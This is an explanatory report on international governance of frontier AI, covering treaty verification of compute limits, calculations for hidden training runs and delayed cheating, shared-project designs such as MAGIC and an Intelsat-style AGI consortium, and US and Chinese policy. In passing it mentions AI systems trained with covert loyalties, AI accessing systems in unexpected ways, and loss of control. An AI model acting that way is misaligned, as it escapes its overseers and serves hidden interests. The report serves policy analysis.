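For undeclared sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would have to agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft lets both countries gather intelligence independently, and a veto would look suspicious, but the veto is still a serious weakness in a treaty meant to reassure them about each other.

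The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand challenge inspections and gives them no right to refuse one. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no state has ever demanded one.

Armies and intelligence agencies won't want foreign inspectors in their data centres, so the draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. But a government could most easily run a secret project at those same sites.

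#### Devices on and near chips

Inspectors can count chips, but they can't see what the chips are computing. Engineers have proposed building the check into the hardware. A chip could report how its owner is using it, stop working unless several governments renewed its licence, or contain a switch that lets others turn it off.

These devices are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ones that could withstand a competent state trying to cheat undetected. Less secure versions might take only months. Adding the technology to old chips might then take another year or two. A state would also have to trust that its rival had not put a secret flaw in the device.

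Monitoring equipment outside the chip avoids some of these problems. With the algorithms of 2025, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could therefore connect chips with slow cables, which would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. They could also measure power use, or ask the operator to declare each job and then rerun some jobs to check whether the results match.

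Baker and colleagues propose a "digital perimeter" that records the traffic of a whole cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a related idea, which is to record the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. These records would provide raw evidence of what the cluster had been doing, but inspectors would still need other methods to work out whether that activity was legal.

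#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Research can be much harder to detect than training. Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, from code reviews to sting operations, and puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding secret projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already rewards informants with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

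Inspectors could also interview researchers. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a government could keep track of many of them. It might avoid lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law.

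These methods depend on a secret project needing many people. If AI systems did most of the research, a handful of loyal officials might be enough to run it, and offering to bring a whistleblower's family to safety abroad would not work on the AI systems. Governments could monitor AI systems more intrusively than human researchers, but only if they knew where the systems were running.

### What could a hidden data centre do?

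An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real training uses perhaps 40% of that, or about 4×10^14. The time needed for a training run is therefore

time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4×10^14)

Suppose a state wants to secretly train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit. Training would take 29 days with 10,000 chips, 290 days with 1,000 chips, and about eight years with 100 chips. A site with 16 chips, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored, would need about 50 years.

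On these figures, the most worrying sites have between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, because satellites may miss them and they could finish the run in a year or less. A site with 100 chips would be much harder to find but too slow to matter much unless algorithms improved.

Scher and colleagues assume that chips work faster, at about 10^15 useful operations a second, because developers can train with less precise arithmetic. This would cut each training time by 60%, so training on 1,000 chips would take about 117 days. A secret project would also need time for experiments and failed runs, which these calculations leave out.

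If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, reaching the same capability would take a third as much compute as the year before. The table shows how long the training run would take if it started now or later.

| Hidden chips | Start now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
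| 100 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 320 days | 107 days |
| 16 | 50 years | 17 years | 5.5 years | 1.8 years |

A patient cheat would therefore wait before starting. If a run would take T years today and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, starting after t years means finishing after

t + T/g^t

If research cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a developer with 100 chips would finish soonest by waiting about two years and then training for eleven months. That takes 2.9 years in total, compared with 7.9 if training starts immediately. With 16 chips, the total falls from 50 years to about four and a half. A treaty that capped training but allowed open research might therefore fail within five years, even if inspectors found every cluster above the limit.

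Restricting research would slow a project considerably. If algorithms improved by only 20% a year (an arbitrary figure), a project with 16 chips would need at least 17 years. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would shorten the run on 1,000 chips from 290 days to 40, perhaps with no warning to inspectors.

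Scher reports that researchers developed around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a secret team would still need many more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful.

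A treaty might keep large secret projects from getting far, and it could make small ones slow and risky. It could not guarantee that every small team would be caught, and it would become less likely to work each year that research continued.

### One success and one failure in arms control

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. For thirteen years, inspectors could visit sites that had made the missiles. They stood at the gates, weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and x-rayed some of them. They did not have to enter the trucks or the factories, which made the arrangement easier for both armies to accept. The inspections ended in 2001, well before the treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

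Verification failed in North Korea, which had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and so committed not to build nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s, intelligence from other governments suggested that it had produced undeclared plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, eventually left the treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, which did not stop the programme.

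Inspectors had good reason to suspect North Korea but could not get in. Under the missile treaty, both governments had decided to comply and wanted each other to see it, and the banned missiles were too large to smuggle out easily. AI resembles the missile case in some ways, since frontier training needs large buildings and specialised hardware. But an inspector at the gate of a data centre can't tell legal from illegal computing, so an AI treaty would need much more intrusive checks than the missile treaty did.

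A state could also withdraw, as North Korea did. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state would give up or disable its monitored chips. A government that had decided to build superintelligence might seize the chips instead. With 100,000 of them, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in three days. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to slow such a breakout, including switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, or moving important hardware to a third country. They left these out of the draft to keep it as undemanding as possible.

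Earlier negotiators dealt with weak verification by banning less. The test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could similarly begin with data centres of more than 10,000 chips, which states can already monitor, and cover smaller ones as monitoring improves. This would be easier to agree on, but a state that wanted to cheat would know how small to keep its sites.

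### Would armies give up what they want?

Even good verification is useless if governments don't want the limit, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect militaries to want the capabilities that a moratorium would ban. Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into well-defended networks. The result may persuade a safety official to stop and a general in charge of cyberwarfare to hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that without good verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would do the same.

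Katzke and Futerman, who see a trust dilemma, reply that verification can give each side enough confidence in the other to hold back. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy, and that inspections have worked best under those conditions.

Their argument is stronger for superintelligence than for the steps that lead to it. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to a bank, an army and a laboratory trying to automate its own research. A ban on such models would therefore affect the economy and the armed forces long before any project was recognisably about superintelligence. But the MIRI draft would let armies keep using the models they already have. They would have to forgo better ones, but so would their rivals, so the sacrifice would be smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

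Verification also doesn't have to be perfect to change a government's decision. In the earlier game with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state held back only if it was more than 64% confident that its rival would too. Suppose it starts out 50% confident, and its inspectors would catch a cheat 60% of the time. If they find nothing, its confidence should rise to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71%

The inspectors would need to catch a cheat only about 45% of the time for the state to go on restraining itself, provided the state already fears losing control of AI.

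The same condition applied to nuclear weapons. Hatz describes an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that both would gain from limiting the spread of the bomb. On this view, a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. Scher and colleagues accept that there was no political will for their treaty in 2025.

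One proposal is to start with measures that need less verification, such as hotlines, limited declarations of chips, and joint research on verification methods. Some verification work has to begin well before a treaty. If secure devices for chips take up to five years to develop, a government that waits for a crisis before funding them will have to rely on inspectors, satellites and informants.

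## Would a shared international project be safer than rival ones?

States that can't fully verify a limit on AI could try building the most dangerous systems together, so that no member has to fear another's project. Inspectors would still have to search for secret data centres. But if the shared project were the only legal one, any large training run they found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Governments once considered a similar arrangement for the atomic bomb.

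### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to hand the technology to an international body. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. It built on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American government study from earlier that year. According to Hatz, the new body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. No great power could have used its UN veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

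The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it wanted to keep its own veto. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviets saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had learned to build a bomb, while the Americans would have kept their knowledge whatever happened to the plan. Other scholars in the review also blame the plan's failure on the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics.

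The same obstacles would arise with AI. A country that was behind would have to stop its own work and trust the leader to share later. Washington and Beijing would each want a veto over enforcement, which would let either of them break the rules without being punished. But China already knows how to build advanced AI, so joining a shared project would not leave it as far behind as the Soviet Union would have been.

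The plan's failure hasn't discouraged everyone. Hatz describes work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. A shock from AI might create a similar opening, which is a reason to work out the details of such proposals beforehand.

### A single world laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the closest AI equivalent of the Baruch Plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above a set limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in MIRI's draft treaty. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would still be allowed.

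MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to build versions that researchers could prove safe. It would move on to stronger models only if that worked. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be scientific discoveries, perhaps in medicine, because it could begin with narrow systems built for particular scientific problems. All members could have these discoveries, since sharing them costs almost nothing.

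Every country could join the project, but only a vetted group of researchers would do the most sensitive work. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that putting all the research in one place could slow work on safety, since a variety of teams would probably make faster progress. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would somewhat weaken security and control.

The plan doesn't include a voting rule or address political feasibility. *Taking control* (2023), which adopts the same plan, says it would give the world "democratic oversight" of AI. But the United States and India would probably disagree about whether that means one vote per country, per person or per dollar. The lack of a voting rule is a large gap, because disputes about who could overrule whom helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

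A "CERN for AI" is a looser idea. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where governments share the cost of machines too expensive for most of them to build alone. Each member state has one vote on its council, and the laboratory publishes its results. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a Euractiv report from July 2024 that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signalled support for a €100 billion CERN for AI.

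An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would be one more competitor unless its members also restricted rival laboratories, which CERN does not need to do. Sharing results as openly as CERN does would also be dangerous if they included the weights of a powerful model. Belfield's own plan combines a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies with domestic regulation and international agreements modelled on nuclear ones.

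### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, is a more detailed example of how a leading state might share a technology. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that the comparison is useful because satellites had both commercial and strategic value, as AGI would.

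The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. Members invested in the system, paid to use the satellites and received a return. They also got free access to all the inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

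Each country's share of the votes depended on its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. That share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, so the other members could never outvote it. But fourteen kinds of important decision required the US votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support for those decisions.

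If members still disagreed after 60 days about certain matters, such as the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan could then provide the necessary votes, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
| --- | --- | --- |
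| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, with a minimum of 50.5% | No more than 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The United States got favourable terms for Intelsat in 1964 by promising to renegotiate them later. It expected to have less control under the new terms, but it cared most about early decisions, especially which kind of satellite to use. The bargain also sped Intelsat up. Negotiations took two years, the first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, but it stayed small.

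Intelsat shows that a leading state will sometimes share control when it could have gone ahead alone. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because no country's survival depended on who ran the telephone satellites. Armed forces also kept separate classified systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. If armed forces kept similarly separate AI projects, the most dangerous race would continue outside the shared project.

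### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan is not a founder, in the hope of making China more likely to join later.

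The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the AI. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obey the limits on training, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies could buy shares but not vote.

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to set on its aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries real influence over a few decisions should bring most of the benefits of sharing without much bureaucracy.

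How much influence the other countries would have depends on whether shares owned by companies count in the vote. If every share counted, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, barely more than two-thirds, so the United States would need almost all of its allies or votes from countries that joined later. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds by itself. It would then be restrained only by the rule that at least five of the other eight founders must agree.

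Votes mean little if the United States can take over the project. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, so the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut them down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards would have to work against an American government that physically controlled half the chips and perhaps had the help of a very capable AI.

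Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without permission, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. To get permission, a developer would have to accept oversight to check that its model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members.

### Shares instead of votes

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to companies and let foreign governments and ordinary people abroad buy shares in them. Those shareholders would profit even if an American company built AGI first. The host government would regulate the company or partner with it, and investors would get stronger protection against seizure of their property. There could be one such company or several.

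Bostrom considers the model very imperfect but more practical than a new international body, especially if AGI arrives soon. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, he thinks it would be robust because it relies on long-tested property rights. But those rights depend on the state choosing to respect them. A government with a decisive strategic advantage could cancel foreign shares, and the shareholders could not stop it.

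Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the related problem that, if an intelligence explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world in practice. Company boards were not designed to oversee that much political power, and a chief executive with a superintelligent AI could outwit the directors or ignore them. Open Global Investment is therefore better at spreading profits than control.

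| Design | Who can join | Who votes | Who owns or benefits | Outside projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | All countries | Not settled | All members share the benefits | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| CERN for AI | Member governments | One vote each, if it copies CERN | Members, with published results | No ban unless members add one |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | Countries, by equity, with 52% for the US | Investors, plus a share for countries that obey the limits | Need permission above 10^27 FLOP |
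| Open Global Investment | Investors anywhere | Shareholders, under the host state's rules | Shareholders | Allowed, within those rules |

### One project or several?

Merging rival projects has drawbacks even if all the owners are friendly. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that combining Western countries' AGI work would probably be harmful.

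The main argument for a single project is that it would have no Western competitor to beat. It could also pool chips to get further ahead of China, then use part of that lead to work on safety. Staff could share their safety research without helping a rival. But teams inside the project might still compete, and a government that had merged its laboratories in order to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause. China could respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan, and the lead might then be no longer than before.

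Several projects can check one another. Companies have reasons to expose flaws in a competitor's AI and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives the rest of society access to those systems. A single project could keep its best AI to itself. It could probably also hide a secret loyalty more easily (training an AI to covertly serve one person or faction), because fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect it.

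A single project could be easier or harder to secure than several separate ones. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target. If it were very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects had. International membership makes security harder. One commenter on Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project could not stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable.

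Suppose a single project has a 4% chance of losing control of its AI and a 10% chance that someone uses it to seize power. Suppose also that having five projects would cut the chance of a seizure to 2%, but that each project could lose control of its own AI.

| Case | Loss of control | Seizure of power | At least one of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One project | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Five projects, each with a separate 4% risk | 18.5% | 2% | 20.1% |
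| Five regulated projects, each with a separate 2% risk | 9.6% | 2% | 11.4% |
| Five projects that would all fail for the same reason | 4% | 2% | 5.9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why regulation matters so much. Without it, the single project is safer in this example unless the five share the same weakness. If regulation halves the danger at each company, several projects are safer. Forethought thinks such regulation is quite feasible, and it estimates the risk of disaster from misaligned AI at below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who worries more about misalignment, or trusts regulators less, could accept the rest of its argument and still prefer one project.

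A single project could also be designed to reduce the danger of a seizure of power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, and plans for responding to theft of the model or an attempt by insiders to take power. These measures would help against carelessness but would do less against a determined leader, because the auditors would belong to the organisation they were supposed to restrain.

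There are options between one project and many. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which they could adapt and sell. Companies could also keep working separately but need a central body's approval before training much more capable AI.

In 2026 Forethought tentatively favoured an international project led by the United States, although in 2024 it had opposed a Western merger. The positions are compatible because its main objection in 2024 was the concentration of power, and giving foreign governments real vetoes would make a dictatorship less likely. But the 2026 plan includes training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because it would also give the project enough of a lead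 to slow down later. The project would end the race among democracies, but unless China joined, it might intensify the race with China.

### Why would a leader share its lead?

The United States shared satellites voluntarily. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing a system on others would have undermined both. It also wanted to avoid a monopoly by AT&T, the telephone company, which planned to serve mainly rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build their own system, but realised that they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get.

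American allies have a stronger position in AI, because the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Under Forethought's plan, Washington would get a secure supply of chips, help with the costs, and researchers who might refuse to work for a purely American project. Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment, sell it to China, close their markets or start their own programme. These threats seem unlikely today, but Forethought argues they might not need to be very convincing, because its plan would leave the United States in charge of most decisions.

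Forethought also thinks American leaders would make larger sacrifices if they expected an intelligence explosion. That may be right, but the same belief would make sole control more valuable. A president would have little to lose by sharing AI if they thought it would matter about as much as electricity, but might not want to share it at all if they expected it to bring world dominance.

A leading state would give up the most under MAGIC, because its companies would have to stop their most advanced work. In return, MAGIC offers a safer world and an equitable share of the benefits. Bostrom's proposal would require the least, because the host state keeps its companies and attracts foreign capital. The designs that a leading state would accept most easily also give its rivals the least protection.

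China is the hardest case for Forethought's plan. Countries that obeyed the training limits would divide 10% of the equity, half of it equally and half by population, so China would get about 1%. Even 1% of an enormous new economy could be a lot of money, and China could buy more equity if it joined. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. But money can't make that promise believable, and Beijing might see the plan much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

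The treaty would be interim, and members would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States kept a similar promise over Intelsat, but everyone had expected its technological lead to shrink. After AGI, its lead might be growing, which would give it much less reason to give up votes.

### Sharing under threat

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) would pressure the leader into sharing. It extends MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by using such threats to push states into a common institution. One person proposed it on an internet forum, and a longer version is still unfinished.

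This institution would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few remote sites, develop AI there and monitor how its members used it. Over time, countries would get a share of computing power that better reflected their population and needs. To stop the institution from becoming tyrannical, a large minority of members (perhaps 30%) could switch off its computers, and individual states could bomb the sites as a last resort.

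France, Britain and other European countries would first form an open coalition and make their nuclear forces harder to destroy. They would then warn all states, including allies, that developing AI past certain points outside a shared framework would threaten their security. If the warnings failed, they could impose trade restrictions, then escalate to cyberattacks, sabotage and eventually missile strikes.

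The proposal's optimism rests partly on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put its members' coal and steel industries under a common authority after the Second World War. France announced the idea in May 1950, six countries signed the treaty less than a year later, and the institutions were working by the summer of 1952. But those countries joined willingly, so their speed is little evidence of how the United States would react if an ally threatened its data centres.

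European governments would also be threatening the country they depend on for much of their defence, which makes the threat harder to believe. The 30% rule would let smaller countries stop a dangerous project, but a bloc with enough members could also use the switch to extract unrelated concessions.

The strategy's author isn't sure that the approach would do more good than harm. If no such institution exists by the time AI can automate much of AI research, the author would settle for a US-led alliance of democracies that pools its computing power and pauses at that point. This fallback resembles Forethought's plan and would probably exclude China.

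## What are the United States, China and other states doing?

Governments have adopted none of the more ambitious proposals. The United States treats AI as a race it intends to win, while China calls for global rules but refuses to slow down. In the autumn of 2026 the two countries agreed on a few safeguards, most of them vague.

### American policy

The White House set out its aims in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its three parts are faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centres, and American leadership in diplomacy and security. The administration also wanted to sell friendly countries a full package of American chips, models and software. At home, as Rendall and colleagues note, it was determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

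It is less clear what would count as winning. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, the policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes three possible aims.

- Military victory. A state treats AI as a weapon, builds it first and guards it closely, even from friends.
- Economic victory. It treats AI more like oil and sells as much as possible.
- Spheres of influence. It sells AI on conditions that tie other countries to its side and shut out its rival.

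Leicht thinks the Action Plan mostly aims at market share, although factions in the administration were still fighting over each decision when the plan came out. A government can't both restrict access to its best AI and sell it everywhere, which may help explain why Washington has tightened its chip controls while still licensing some sales to China.

In September 2026 Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he said much the same at a press conference on 20 November, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. But Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he also announced "joint guardrails" with China there. After the summit he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and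 called the technology "almost completely good", while adding that "we have to be careful".

These statements are consistent if the safety rules are mild enough not to interfere with the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to see it this way. He calls the race and the safeguards "two very different" things and says of the race that "we must stay ahead".

The main American safety measure is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it in September 2026, and officials met the companies on 3 December to set some target dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will make sure that the models "do not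 access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 minimum standards for these controls should be in place, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The concern about unexpected access fits what went wrong at Hugging Face, so the accord addresses a real problem. But it is weak, because companies hire their own auditors and break no law if they miss a deadline. The deadlines also cover only monitoring and review, not how capable AI may become or how quickly.

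Washington depends on these companies because they pay for most of the research. Segal reports that the federal government put about $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. But after Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, even as American forces used its Claude model in operations in Iran. Other companies may now be less willing to refuse a government request, which would remove one check on a president who wanted to misuse AI.

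Some members of Congress want stricter rules. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgment and accountability in military uses of AI, but Congress has not passed either. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She took this position in response to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who helped write the case for MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Meanwhile, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

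### Chinese policy

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus programme of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, which is closer to Leicht's idea of economic victory than to a secret weapons project. Leicht thinks China may be releasing open models partly to undercut American companies.

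Abroad, China presents itself as a supporter of common rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. When a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This also serves China's interests, because a UN process would make it harder for the United States and its allies to write the rules among themselves.

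Xi has spoken about control in fairly general terms. At the White House on 24 September he urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He repeated the phrase in Shenzhen, where he told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to Xinhua's account of the conversation, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

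Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that regulators should not slow it because of one fear or another. He made an exception for systems that might go beyond their design or change their own aims, according to SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*.

Gao's exception, for AI that changes its own aims, is close to what American researchers worry about when they discuss loss of control, so scientists in the two countries might agree on which systems to restrict even if they disagree about pace. But developers can't reliably tell in advance which systems will change their own aims. If they had to find out before building anything stronger, they would probably have to slow down after all. Gao is an adviser, and the Chinese government may not share his view exactly.

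China's other priority is to stop depending on American suppliers. Alibaba is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). On 4 December Guo warned Washington against creating a "technological iron curtain". Yet Beijing has also proposed its own export controls, on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. This is a notable change from July 2025, when Leicht thought China was too far behind to restrict its exports.

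### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The American case for racing depends heavily on the belief that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, writes in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors are sincere, but note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

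Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, made a similar argument in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025. He wrote that AI researchers first proposed controlling chips to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and that from about 2021 this concern narrowed into a policy aimed at China. He said the companies that built China's best models were civilian and had little or no connection to its armed forces. He thought officials in Beijing knew about the American idea that the first country to reach AGI would dominate, but probably hadn't thought it through. He worried most that American policy would turn an imagined race into a real one.

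There is also opposing evidence. An NBC News report of October 2025, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a contrary view, described growing talk of superintelligence in China. A month earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the long-term goal. Segal points to military-civil fusion, a policy of passing technology from civilian companies to the armed forces, and says the Communist Party is clearly in command of the industry. Triolo, however, calls military-civil fusion "largely misunderstood". Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

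This evidence shows that China wants powerful AI for its armed forces as well as its economy, but not that the government is trying to reach superintelligence first. A government that expected the contest to end within two years would probably buy every good chip it could get. But China has mostly passed up the H200 chips that Washington is willing to license, even though Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China's chip industry is many years behind. Accepting worse chips now to become independent later makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest.

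The small orders have other possible explanations. Chinese officials may distrust American chips, or companies may be getting better ones illegally. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. Beijing could also be hiding a state project, and a Chinese company could pursue superintelligence without being told to.

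On balance, the public evidence supports Triolo and Ó hÉigeartaigh on what China had been doing, but it is weaker evidence of what China will do next. Triolo wrote more than a year before METR found AI speeding up research at Anthropic, and Chinese leaders can read the same findings. If they changed their minds, the party's hold over the companies could let them change course quickly.

### What the two governments have agreed

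The two countries have reached three main understandings since 2024.

| Date | What the leaders agreed | Where it appears | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024, Biden and Xi | People, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Public statement | How either side could check |
| September 2026, Trump and Xi | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Texts from both governments | Which incidents count and what to report |
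| 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi | People take part in military decisions that involve AI | Remarks by American officials | Which actions are "major" and what a person has to do |

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" in an otherwise almost identical text (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Despite the White House's name for it, the dialogue is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the strict sense.

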